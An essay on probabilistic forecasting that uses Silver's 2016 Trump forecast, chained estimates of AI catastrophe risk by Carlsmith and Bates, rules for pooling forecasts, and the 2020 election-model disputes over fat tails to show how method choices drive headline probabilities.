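In August 2015 Nate Silver did the same kind of multiplication for Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages he thought Trump would have to survive: the "free-for-all", heightened scrutiny, the first contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%, and he put Trump's overall chance at 2%. According to Fortune (2016), he compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whose earlier campaigns had failed.

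Silver then slowly raised the figure for Trump, who went on to win the nomination. The passage quoted in Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* gives 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January.

In March 2016, after Trump had passed the first four stages, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Silver had put each of the two remaining stages at 50%, which implied that Trump then had a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

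Yudkowsky thought people who multiply stages tend to make three mistakes. They fail to use conditional probabilities, and even those who know to use them find it hard to imagine how much their opinions would change if the early stages went against them. They forget that an event may come about in more than one way, although he didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. To match the market's 74%, a forecaster would have had to give Trump about 86% at each of the last two stages, which would have sounded overconfident in 2015.

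We can use the market price to check how much of Silver's error the argument explains. If we replace his last two stages with a combined 74% and keep the first four at 50% each, Trump's chance rises from 1.6% to 4.6%, which is still very low. Even this estimate slightly favours Yudkowsky, because traders in March knew how easily Trump had won the early contests, not just that he had won them. Most of the remaining error must lie in the first four stages, where Silver repeatedly judged the same candidate's appeal to the same voters.

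Silver later thought that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been right, according to a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). Giving Trump a 70% chance at each of the six stages, instead of 50%, would have produced a forecast in that range, since 0.7⁶ is 12%. Trump's win was six times as likely under a 12% forecast as under a 2% one, so it is good evidence that 2% was too low, but not that Trump should have been the favourite.

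Silver's own explanation was that he had not built a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed and argued that the polls had long pointed to Trump. Multiplying six numbers had made a personal judgment look like a calculation. Grindley, in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, quotes Silver's prediction from that August that the campaign would "fail by one means or another", which suggests that Silver had reached his conclusion before he chose the numbers.

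The episode affected how people read the forecasts for the general election. In October 2016 FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about a 15% chance of becoming president. Shenk (2016) wrote in *Democracy's Revenge* that this estimate would be more comforting if the site's forecasters had not spent much of 2015 dismissing him. Wang was right that Silver should have trusted the polls in the primaries, but Wang trusted them too much in November.

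### The case for multiplying anyway

An event that needs six things to happen cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. People who hear a detailed story often feel that the whole story is more probable than one of its parts, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Listing the steps is good protection against it. If each probability is conditional on the steps before it, and the event needs every step, multiplying the probabilities cannot bias the answer.

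Yudkowsky was harshest about blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, that he had looked for other routes to success and found none nearly as likely, and that he would have liked cryonics to work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he also defended the general method, because working through the steps makes a forecaster think about what could go wrong. He thought two examples of failure were too few to call it a fallacy.

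One reader of the exchange showed why intending to account for links between steps may not be enough. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a patient would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop a way to revive people. A forecaster with about thirty steps would have to keep rethinking all the later ones in this way. In defense of breaking questions into steps, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting team, recalled that the best forecasters there did it all the time.

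Carlsmith discussed these objections in his report. He rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If he had been avoiding extreme probabilities, the shorter chain should have given a higher answer. But he had deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent, and he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six steps. The agreement is therefore only weak evidence that he wasn't avoiding them. He also warned that a forecaster who uses very few premises, or estimates the conclusion directly, can fail to notice how many things have to happen.

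### "Dissolving" AI risk

Alex Bates, a health economist who posted online as Froolow, used Carlsmith's structure to reach a much lower headline estimate of 1.6%. Bates entered the paper, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, in a contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 15% if advanced AI is invented.

Bates asked 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps like Carlsmith's. Bates then combined their answers using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to explain why nobody has found alien civilisations. A computer picked a random respondent's answer separately for each step and multiplied the six answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times, and more than half of the products were below 3%.

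A low estimate for one step affects the product more than a high one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that most of the average risk comes from a few possible worlds where the risk is very high.

The headline figure depends heavily on the method used to summarise the 5,000 products, as the table shows. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates more influence than a plain average does. Bates gave some of the table's figures in the essay and others in replies to readers.

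| How to combine the survey answers | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each person directly for the overall risk | | 23.2% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then average over people | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix different people's answers at random, multiply, then average | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The right-hand column offers a better test of Yudkowsky's objection than Silver's forecast does, because the same people estimated the risk both ways. Their own steps implied a risk about a tenth as large as the one they stated directly. Yudkowsky's argument predicts a gap in that direction, though the survey can't show which figure is closer to the truth. (Bates thought the answers were consistent, because multiplying the group's average for each step gives 18.7%. But that calculation averages before it multiplies, which hides how low many individual products were.)

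The two plain averages differ because the steps are linked. People who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others, and mixing their answers at random removed that pattern. This cut the average from 17.3% to 9.7%, although gaps in the survey data account for some of the drop. The calculation is the same as in the example of the two worlds, with people in place of worlds. Bates accepted that this was the strongest argument against the method, but found the correlations between most steps fairly weak and thought the main conclusion would still hold.

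A more basic problem is that 1.6% understates the overall chance of a catastrophe implied by the 5,000 products. In about 5% of them the risk was 50% or more, and those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. The method suits the question about aliens because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know how likely it is that the number of civilisations is zero, and a low typical value makes that more likely. The chance of an AI catastrophe is the plain average over the possible worlds, including the few where the risk is very high.

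The headline estimate also depends on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Bates's distinction between low-risk and high-risk worlds is still useful because, if the risk is either tiny or enormous, it is very valuable to find out which. The essay recommended spending much more on that research. The research could focus on whether a misbehaving AI could go on to overpower humanity, the question on which the survey's self-described experts and other respondents disagreed most. The experts' average estimate was 76%, compared with 57% among all respondents.

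### Letting the structure vary

Readers also objected that Bates had varied the numbers in the chain but not the chain itself. All 5,000 runs assumed that a catastrophe needs six things to go wrong. Bates agreed that this was a serious limitation and said that dealing with it would take a separate essay. The search for models with explicit probabilities had found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that reused its structure. Bates did try merging the six steps into four, which made extremely low risks rarer but hardly changed the headline result. This was a limited test because the four-step model was still a chain.

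The survey's third step was that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic, and the average answer was 62.5%. The other 37.5% of cases add nothing to the total, even though they are the ones where someone gives that order. Bates was following the contest's rules, which asked only about AI that is out of control, so the result leaves out deliberate mass destruction and is not an estimate of the whole risk from AI.

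Whether the chain lists steps toward a catastrophe or steps toward preventing one has an even larger effect. Suppose again that there are three steps, each either 10% or 90% likely, but now independent. If all three must go wrong to cause a catastrophe, half of the combinations give a risk below 1%. If all three must go right to prevent one, half of the combinations give a risk above 99%. The plain averages are 12.5% and 87.5%, the same as using 50% for every step. So being less sure about each number makes the typical case look safer or more dangerous depending only on which way the forecaster wrote the chain.

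A small model can include this kind of doubt by weighting several structures. The three below use Carlsmith's numbers where possible.

- **The original chain.** All six premises must hold, and the risk is 5.1%.
- **A shorter chain.** Carlsmith noted that somebody might build such systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or release unsafe ones by accident. This version drops the second and third premises and lowers the fourth from 65% to 40%, since safe systems might now be easy to build. The risk is 65% × 40% × 40% × 95%, or 9.9%.
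- **A chain of safeguards.** Once such systems exist, researchers must find a way to control them, every important developer must use it, and governments must catch the failures that remain. If each has an 80% chance, all three succeed 51.2% of the time. The risk is 65% × 48.8%, or 31.7%.

| Weight on original chain | Weight on shorter chain | Weight on safeguards | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
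| 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 13.0% |

The weights, the 40% and the 80% are invented, so the totals only illustrate how parameter uncertainty differs from structural uncertainty. If a forecaster varies the six numbers independently around Carlsmith's values, the average stays at 5.1% however wide the ranges are, but putting a modest weight on another structure changes it. In the middle row, the chain of safeguards has a tenth of the weight and contributes more than a third of the total.

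More careful estimates of the steps would not settle the disagreement about these weights. The case for the chain of safeguards is that many companies and governments will be able to build powerful AI, and a single careless developer could cause a disaster. Carlsmith shared some of this worry and was pessimistic about international cooperation. The case for his original chain is that people have survived other dangers by reacting as problems appeared, without having every safeguard ready in advance. He expected smaller accidents to give warning before a very large one. The original chain deserves more weight if developers and governments respond to such accidents by fixing the cause, and the chain of safeguards deserves more if one developer can keep taking the same risks after the others have stopped.

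## Rules for combining several forecasts into one

The small model with three structures took a weighted average of its answers, which gave 8.7%. Another common rule, applied to the same answers and weights, would have given 7.1%. A gap that small rarely matters, but it grows as the forecasts move apart. The two camps that debated AI risk for eight weeks ended at 20% and 0.12%. With equal weights, the first rule combines those into 10% and the second into 1.7%.

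### The formulas

Suppose that n forecasters give probabilities p₁ to pₙ for the same event, and that each has a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The *linear pool* is the weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The *median* is the middle forecast, or the average of the two middle ones if n is even.

The *log-odds pool* uses a different scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% is odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The pool averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability:

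ln( P/(1 − P) ) = w₁ ln( p₁/(1 − p₁) ) + … + wₙ ln( pₙ/(1 − pₙ) ).

Averaging the log odds with equal weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds together and taking the nth root, so many writers call it the geometric mean of the odds. Bates used it to get the 1.6% headline figure.

*Extremizing* is a further step after pooling. Write L for the log-odds of the pooled forecast and L₀ for the log-odds of the prior from which the forecasters started. The new log-odds are

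L₀ + d × (L − L₀).

If the factor d is 1, the pool is unchanged, and a larger d moves it further from the prior. Many forecasters use a prior of 50%, which makes L₀ zero, so extremizing just multiplies the log-odds by d.

In 2016 the five models gave Trump chances of winning of 29%, 15%, 8%, 2% and 1%. Their log-odds are −0.90, −1.73, −2.44, −3.89 and −4.60, which average −2.71. The average corresponds to odds of 0.066, or a probability of 6.2%. The table uses equal weights and a prior of 50%.

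| Rule | Trump's chance in 2016 | AI existential catastrophe by 2100, from 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 11% | 10% |
| Median | 8% | 10% |
| Log-odds pool | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Log-odds pool, extremized with d = 1.5 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Log-odds pool, extremized with d = 2 | 0.4% | 0.03% |

Because Trump won, the rules score worse the further down the table they are. If Clinton had won, the order would have been reversed. No rule gave Trump as high a chance as FiveThirtyEight did, because the first three can't go outside the range of the forecasts and extremizing moved the pooled forecast further toward Clinton.

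### If one of the forecasters is right

The linear pool is exactly right if one of the forecasts is correct and nobody knows which. If each of the five 2016 models had a one in five chance of being the correct one, Trump's chance of winning was the average of their forecasts. Bayesian model averaging applies the same rule but weights each model according to its record.

Competing models often make assumptions that can't both be true. The typical polling error for an election can't be both half a point and 4 points, and a catastrophe can't both require six things to go wrong and require only one of several safeguards to fail. A forecaster who is unsure which assumption is right should average the models' probabilities.

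The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds an argument based on decisions. The expected loss from a disaster is proportional to its probability, so the difference between 20% and 10% matters much more to a decision-maker than the difference between 0.12% and 0.012%. Suppose a safeguard would remove the whole risk of an AI catastrophe at a cost of 5% of what the catastrophe would destroy. If the two camps are equally likely to be right, the expected loss is 10% of what the catastrophe would destroy, and the safeguard is worth buying. Somebody who used the log-odds pool would put the risk at 1.7% and reject the safeguard.

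But experts often know different things. Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed a 0.04% chance and the others 49.98% each. Another expert looks under the second bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04% and the others 49.98% each. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but both experts give it 49.98%, so the linear pool does too. The log-odds pool, extended to three outcomes, gives 94.6%.

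### Averaging the evidence

The log-odds pool does better with the beds because log-odds measure the strength of evidence. When forecasters learn something new, they multiply their odds by the Bayes factor, which adds the factor's logarithm to their log-odds. Each forecaster's log-odds are therefore the prior's log-odds plus the evidence that forecaster has seen. If the forecasters share a prior, averaging their log-odds gives the prior's log-odds plus the average of their evidence.

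The log-odds pool treats a very low probability as very strong evidence against the event, so one overconfident forecast can badly distort the result. Wang's Princeton model would have given Trump about 1 chance in 10 million if it had used a bell curve instead of a curve with fat tails. Replacing Princeton's 1% with that number cuts the log-odds pool from 6.2% to 0.7%, while the linear pool drops only from 11% to 10.8% and the median stays at 8%. A single forecast of zero would make the log-odds pool zero, whatever the other forecasts were.

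Two examples from readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* show that the right rule for combining forecasts depends on more than the probabilities themselves. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which is obviously far too high. In the other, people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them calculate that the chance of a random match is 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks in a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. The ten probabilities are the same in both examples, but the tenth person has good evidence for the higher estimate only in the second.

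Estimates of AI risk raise the same problem, because we can't tell whether the people behind the 0.12% had rejected a bad argument or overlooked a good one. The linear pool gives a low estimate little influence and the log-odds pool gives it a lot, so choosing a rule partly means taking a position on that question.

### Formal properties

Theorists have tried to choose a rule by listing properties that a good one should have. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the main results. One requirement is that if everyone gives the same probabilities, the pooled probabilities should be the same too. Another is that the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities people gave to that event. If there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that meet both requirements.

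The log-odds pool fails the second requirement, so its answers can be inconsistent. Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and that each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The log-odds pool gives A, B and C 32.5% each, which adds up to about 97%. As a reader of the post pointed out, one can rescale the three figures to a third each. But then the pooled chance of A rises from 32.5% to 33.3% only because somebody also asked about B and C. The same could happen if a panel estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe separately for accidents, misuse and war.

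The linear pool has a different fault: its result depends on whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose that late news doubled each 2016 forecaster's odds of a Trump win. If we pool first and then double the odds, the linear pool's 11% becomes 19.8%. If each forecaster updates first, the linear pool gives 18.4%. The log-odds pool gives 11.7% in either order, and this independence from order is called external Bayesianity.

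The linear pool's mismatch arises because the weights were held fixed. News that favours Trump is less surprising to forecasters who already gave him a good chance, so it should also raise their weights. With the weights adjusted, the second calculation also gives 19.8%. Anyone who uses the linear pool because one of the models may be right therefore has to keep updating the weights.

Dietrich and List also point out that linear pooling can make events dependent even when every expert considers them independent. This is an objection to the rule for many purposes, but it can be an advantage in a risk model that multiplies steps, because the steps should be dependent if we don't know which expert is right, as in the example of the two worlds.

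Each rule also has a matching way of scoring forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that the linear pool matches the Brier score and the log-odds pool matches the logarithmic score. With the matching score, the pool always beats the average of the individual scores, and by the same amount whatever happens. In 2016, the linear pool's Brier score was 0.011 better than the five forecasters' average, and it would have been 0.011 better if Clinton had won. The log-odds pool's logarithmic score was better by 0.059 in both cases. Someone who thinks that 1% and 0.1% are very different forecasts has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, and with it the log-odds pool.

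Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as the best use of the evidence. To make the best use of the evidence, they recommend taking a geometric average of the probabilities if group members share the same information, and multiplying the probabilities if each member has private information.

### Shared evidence and separate evidence

Multiplying, like extremizing, can produce an answer more extreme than any of the individual forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* uses a coin example to explain when this makes sense. The coin's chance of landing heads is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen one earlier flip land heads, and each correctly forecasts a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip.

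If the two experts saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, two heads have come up, and the right forecast is 3/4. Any average of 2/3 and 2/3 is 2/3, which is too low in the second case. The right value of d there is about 1.6. Adding the two experts' evidence, with d equal to 2, would give 4/5, which is too high because the two flips give partly the same information about the coin.

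*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) applies the idea to elections. Forecasters may reach different probabilities for a presidential race because they read different articles, or use different parts of the same articles. An average of their forecasts uses only part of what the group knows, and moving the average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, can make up for this.

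Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, worked out how far to extremize an average forecast when nobody knows how much the experts' information overlaps. They assumed only that each extra expert adds less than the one before. The extremizing factor d with the best guaranteed performance is about 1.3 for two experts and 1.5 for five, and it never exceeds 1.73 however many there are. With five experts, a plain average is guaranteed at least 34% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all their information could make. Extremizing raises that guarantee to 41%.

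Their result is about estimates of quantities, such as economic growth, so applying it to probabilities takes some care. If we push the 2016 average of 11% away from 50% by a factor of 1.53 on the probability scale, Trump's chance becomes about −10%. Working on the log-odds scale gives 1.6%, which is at least a valid probability.

The assumption of diminishing returns can also fail. In one of Neyman and Roughgarden's examples, two experts each see a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the two numbers differ. Each expert can only forecast 50%. They would know the answer if they shared their numbers, but no rule for combining the two 50% forecasts can recover it.

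The five forecasters in 2016 had almost the opposite problem, because they relied on nearly the same polls. When forecasters have identical evidence, d should be 1. If they also share an error they haven't allowed for, d should be below 1, which pulls the pool back towards 50%. A d of about a third would have turned the log-odds pool's 6.2% into FiveThirtyEight's 29%.

Extremizing AI risk estimates is even riskier, because there is no agreed prior to push away from. Suppose the two camps had completely separate evidence, so d should be 2. With a prior of 50%, the estimates of 20% and 0.12% combine to 0.03%. With a prior of 0.1%, they combine to 23%. The results differ because 20% is evidence against a catastrophe for someone who started at 50%, but strong evidence for one if they started at 0.1%. Much of the camps' disagreement was about where to start, so neither combined figure deserves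 much trust.

### How the rules have performed

The best evidence for extremizing comes from geopolitical forecasting. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people. Its rule, a log-odds pool with one adjustable extremizing factor, was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. The data didn't determine the factor precisely, and according to the post *Aggregating forecasts*, the best value lay between 1.16 and 3.92. For the five 2016 forecasts, a factor of 1.16 gives Trump a chance of about 1 in 25, and a factor of 3.92 gives him about 1 in 40,000.

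Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who recommended the log-odds pool as a default in 2021, tested the rules on 899 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With extra weight on recent forecasts, the Brier score was 0.122 for the linear pool, 0.121 for the median and 0.116 for the log-odds pool. Extremizing the log-odds pool by 1.55, the factor that worked best in hindsight, lowered its score to 0.111. Extremizing away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved yes, worked better than extremizing away from 50%. The extra weight on recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of pool. Without it, the linear pool scored 0.138 and the log-odds pool 0.130.

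Sevilla made exceptions to the default, recommending the linear pool for models with mutually exclusive assumptions and the median for groups with badly calibrated outliers. These exceptions cover many cases in AI forecasting, where people disagree over models and a few give probabilities close to zero or one.

The debate under *Average probabilities, not log odds* ended with a similar conclusion. The post's writer claimed that the log-odds pool was not correct under any conditions. One reader replied with a simulation in which an event's probability drifts as news comes in and each expert sees it at a random moment. The experts with the most extreme forecasts tend to have looked last, so they know the most, and the log-odds pool beat the average. The same reader thought that such theoretical models were only weak evidence and that people should test the rules in each field.

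Recent tests on language models favour the other side. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts from 70 configurations of language models, sorted into 16 groups whose members had answered the same questions. They learned the weights on about half of the questions and tested them on the rest. In each group, they checked whether two weaker models combined could match the best one.

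| Rule for combining two weaker models | Groups where some pair matched the best model | Share of all 1,121 pairs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% |
| Log-odds pool, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6.2% |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 4.6% |

The learned weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct probabilities that tended to be too high or too low. A control experiment suggested that correcting each model separately would not usually have produced the same gains. The comparison also relies partly on hindsight, since Peng and colleagues used the test results to identify the best model and the successful pairs.

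Larger groups hardly helped. With learned linear weights, the number of successful groups was 11 for pairs, 12 for groups of three, and 11 each for groups of four and five. Peng and colleagues cite 2026 work that found that leading models' forecasts are highly correlated, and that a weaker but more unusual model can add more to a group than another strong one.

All these tests used questions that were resolved soon enough to score, so they are a reasonable guide to combining forecasts of next year's AI benchmarks. But nobody can use past outcomes to learn weights or an extremizing factor for estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, so the case for any rule there depends on beliefs about where the estimates came from.

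### PollyVote and the difference between a good estimate and a good probability

PollyVote, a project that began in 2004, used averaging to forecast the 2016 election. It predicts the candidates' shares of the national vote by combining six kinds of forecast: polls, betting markets, expert judgment, surveys that ask citizens who will win, economic models, and indexes of the candidates' qualities and positions. Its founders average the forecasts within each kind, then average the six results, so that a kind with many forecasts, such as economic models, doesn't get more weight than a kind with only one.

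Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts*, report that PollyVote, which averages six forecasting methods, missed Clinton's share of the two-party vote by 1.9 points on average over the last 100 days. The typical error of the six methods was 2.3 points. The error of an average can never exceed the typical error of its parts, but in 2016 it was only a little smaller. Five of the six methods overstated Clinton's vote, by between 1.1 and 4.8 points, and only the economic models understated it, by 1.5. If the economic models had also overstated it, averaging would not have reduced the error.

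In the six elections before 2016, PollyVote's average error was about 1 point, and it beat every one of its components, which often erred in opposite directions. Past accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing among them in 2016, since the methods with the best records tended to do worse that year. The betting market, previously the second most accurate method, was the worst by a wide margin.

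PollyVote's estimate of the vote share was good compared with those of its component forecasts, but a vote share alone isn't enough to work out how likely an upset is. Its forecasts averaged around 53% for Clinton, 3 points above a tie. If the errors follow a bell curve and average 1 point, as they had in the past, the chance of her losing the national vote is about 1 in 120. If they average 1.9 points, as in 2016, it is about 1 in 10. Nobody knew the 1.9-point average until after the election. The presidency also depends on the Electoral College, so even a perfect forecast of Clinton's 51.1% would not have shown who was going to win.

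Wang's Princeton Election Consortium gave Trump the lowest chance of winning, even though it had the most accurate estimate of the national vote among the seven poll-averaging sites that Graefe and colleagues compared. Its error over the last 100 days was 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 for FiveThirtyEight's polls-only forecast and 2.2 for HuffPost's.

### Combining timelines

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over dates, and there are two natural ways to average several of them. The first is to average the probabilities that forecasters give to each date, which is the linear pool applied year by year. The second is to average the dates, starting with the years by which each forecaster gives a 10% chance, then the years for 20%, and so on.

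Suppose one forecaster expects AI to reach some level of ability around 2030 and another expects it around 2050, and both use a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. Both methods give a median of 2040, but the combined forecasts differ in almost every other respect.

| AI arrives by | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
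| 2030 | 50% | under 0.01% | 25% | 2% |
| 2035 | 84% | 0.1% | 42% | 16% |
| 2040 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 99.9% | 16% | 58% | 84% |
| 2050 | nearly 100% | 50% | 75% | 98% |

Averaging the dates produces a single bell curve centred on 2040, with a 68% chance that AI arrives between 2035 and 2045, although each forecaster gave that decade only a 16% chance. Averaging the probabilities keeps the decade at 16% and leaves two humps, one around each forecaster's date. Applying the geometric rule behind the log-odds pool to the whole curves gives the same answer as averaging the dates, so it also puts most of the probability on years that both forecasters thought unlikely.

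The better method again depends on why the forecasters differ. If each had a noisy reading of the same date, like two thermometers in one room, the truth would probably lie between the readings and averaging the dates would be sensible. But if one expects AI's abilities to keep growing at their present pace and the other expects growth to stall, the truth is likely to be near one date or the other. A government that averaged the dates would see a 2% chance of AI by 2030 and might do nothing before then, although it had no grounds for dismissing a forecaster who put that chance at 50%.

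The medians can also differ. If the second forecaster is less certain and uses a standard deviation of 15 years, averaging the dates still gives a median of 2040, but averaging the probabilities gives 2035. The more confident forecaster has more influence on the linear pool's median, which is only desirable if the confidence is justified. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) examines both the calibration and the spread of combined distributions.

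Averaging dates doesn't work when a forecaster thinks the event may never happen. The median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence doesn't arrive before 2100. If part of that 20% is the chance that it never arrives, that part has no date to average. Averaging probabilities still works, because "never" can be given a probability like any other outcome.

### When to report the spread

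Some philosophers would not reduce a group's opinions to a single number. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject, covers pooling with imprecise probabilities as well as the linear and geometric rules. With an imprecise probability, a group whose members estimate 20% and 0.12% might report the range from 0.12% to 20%. This range shows the disagreement but can be hard to act on.

How much the choice of pooling rule matters depends on the decision. Suppose again that a safeguard would remove the whole risk, with its cost measured as a share of what a catastrophe would destroy. If it costs 0.1%, both camps should want it, because even the lower risk estimate, 0.12%, is greater than the cost. If it costs 25%, neither camp should want it. In these cases the group can decide without choosing a pooling rule. The camps disagree at costs between 0.12% and 20%, and between 1.7% and 10% the decision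 depends on which rule the group uses. Anyone who publishes a single figure for a decision in that range should publish the separate estimates too.

A spread is also more informative than an average when the estimates fall into separate groups. A pooled risk of 10% describes neither group, and a reader who saw only that number might think experts broadly agreed on it. A median arrival date of 2040 has the same problem when some forecasters expect 2030 and others 2050. The reader needs to know what the groups disagree about, because evidence on that question would move the estimate most.

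If forecasters must report a single number, they should choose the rule for combining estimates before they see them. Graefe and colleagues give this advice for elections, because people who choose afterwards may pick the combination that suits their biases. The advice matters even more for AI risk, where someone can combine the same two estimates into a 10% or a 1.7% chance of catastrophe and cite a respectable method for either.

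## Small probabilities and the chance that the model is wrong

Any rule for combining the two camps' estimates of AI risk has to handle the sceptics' 0.12%. A probability that close to zero, like one close to 100%, leaves almost no room for a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Election forecasters faced this problem in 2020, when their models put the probability of one result close to 100% and they argued in public about how extreme a forecast can reasonably be.

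### Thin tails and fat tails

Late in the 2020 campaign, Andrew Gelman and his colleagues' forecast for The Economist gave Joe Biden a 95% chance of beating Donald Trump and over 99% of winning more votes. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, Gelman wondered whether these figures were too high. The model's 95% range for Biden's share of the two-party vote ran from 51.5% to 57.5%, so a tie was about three standard errors below the middle. The probability of a result below a tie is about 0.1% under a bell curve, but 2% under a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, whose tails are a little thinner than those of the curve Wang used in 2016.

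The table shows the chance that a front-runner loses under each curve.

| Lead, in standard errors | Bell curve | t-distribution, 4 degrees of freedom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 19% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.8% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.0% | 15 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.8% | 250 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.4% | 13,000 |

The gap exists partly because this t-distribution is also wider overall. If we shrink it to the same standard deviation as the bell curve, the 2% in the third row becomes 0.7%, which is still five times the bell curve's figure.

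Gelman's team had tried both curves months earlier, when Biden's chance was about 85%. The choice made little difference at that probability, as the first row suggests, so they kept the simpler bell curve. They expected Biden's lead to hold and the model's margin of error to shrink as the election approached. Gelman regretted not working out in the summer that a tie would therefore end up far out in the tail.

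Past elections could not have settled the choice between the t-distribution and the bell curve. Under the t-distribution, a miss of more than three standard errors in either direction happens about once in 25 elections, or once a century. Under the bell curve, it happens about once in 1,500 years. Ten elections without such a miss favour the bell curve by only about 1.5 to 1. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* about the 95% ranges that forecasters routinely publish, since a 1-in-20 surprise should happen only once in 80 years of presidential elections.

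### The 2020 dispute over where to put the fat tails

FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model had fatter tails than The Economist's, but Gelman thought they were in the wrong place. He analysed the site's 40,000 simulated elections in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*. Trump won New Jersey, a safely Democratic state, in about 1% of the runs. He won Alaska in 58% of those runs, compared with 80% of the runs where he lost New Jersey. In the model, then, a huge upset in Trump's favour made him less likely to win elsewhere. Even more oddly, he won Mississippi in 90% of the runs where he lost Washington State but only 31% of those where he won it.

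Gelman had guessed that the modellers gave each state an independent fat-tailed error. After seeing the simulations, he thought this was only part of the explanation, because many pairs of states had low correlations and some had negative ones. He suspected that the modellers had calculated how similar the states were without considering why a forecast might be wrong. Mississippi and Washington are very different, but a nationwide polling error or a late swing would push both the same way.

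Low correlations between states' errors also make the forecasts for individual states too uncertain. Suppose a modeller wants a typical national error of 3 points of vote share and treats the fifty states as equal in size. By the formula for averaging polls, if the correlation is 0.8, the typical error in each state has to be 3.3 points. If the correlation is 0.3, it has to be 5.4 points, because most of the state errors cancel out in the national total. With a bell curve, a candidate expected to get 40% in a state then has about a 1 in 30 chance of winning it, instead of 1 in 700. Something like this may be why FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 2% chance in Alabama.

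Nate Silver replied that FiveThirtyEight had based its correlations on detailed data about voters and that its critics kept raising points that were "more debatable than wrong". He had said earlier that he preferred cautious choices in the tails. One of Gelman's readers offered a better defence, arguing that an upset as large as a Trump win in New Jersey would probably have a local cause and so reveal little about other states. That could justify a correlation of zero, but it can't explain why winning New Jersey should lower Trump's chance in Alaska by 22 points.

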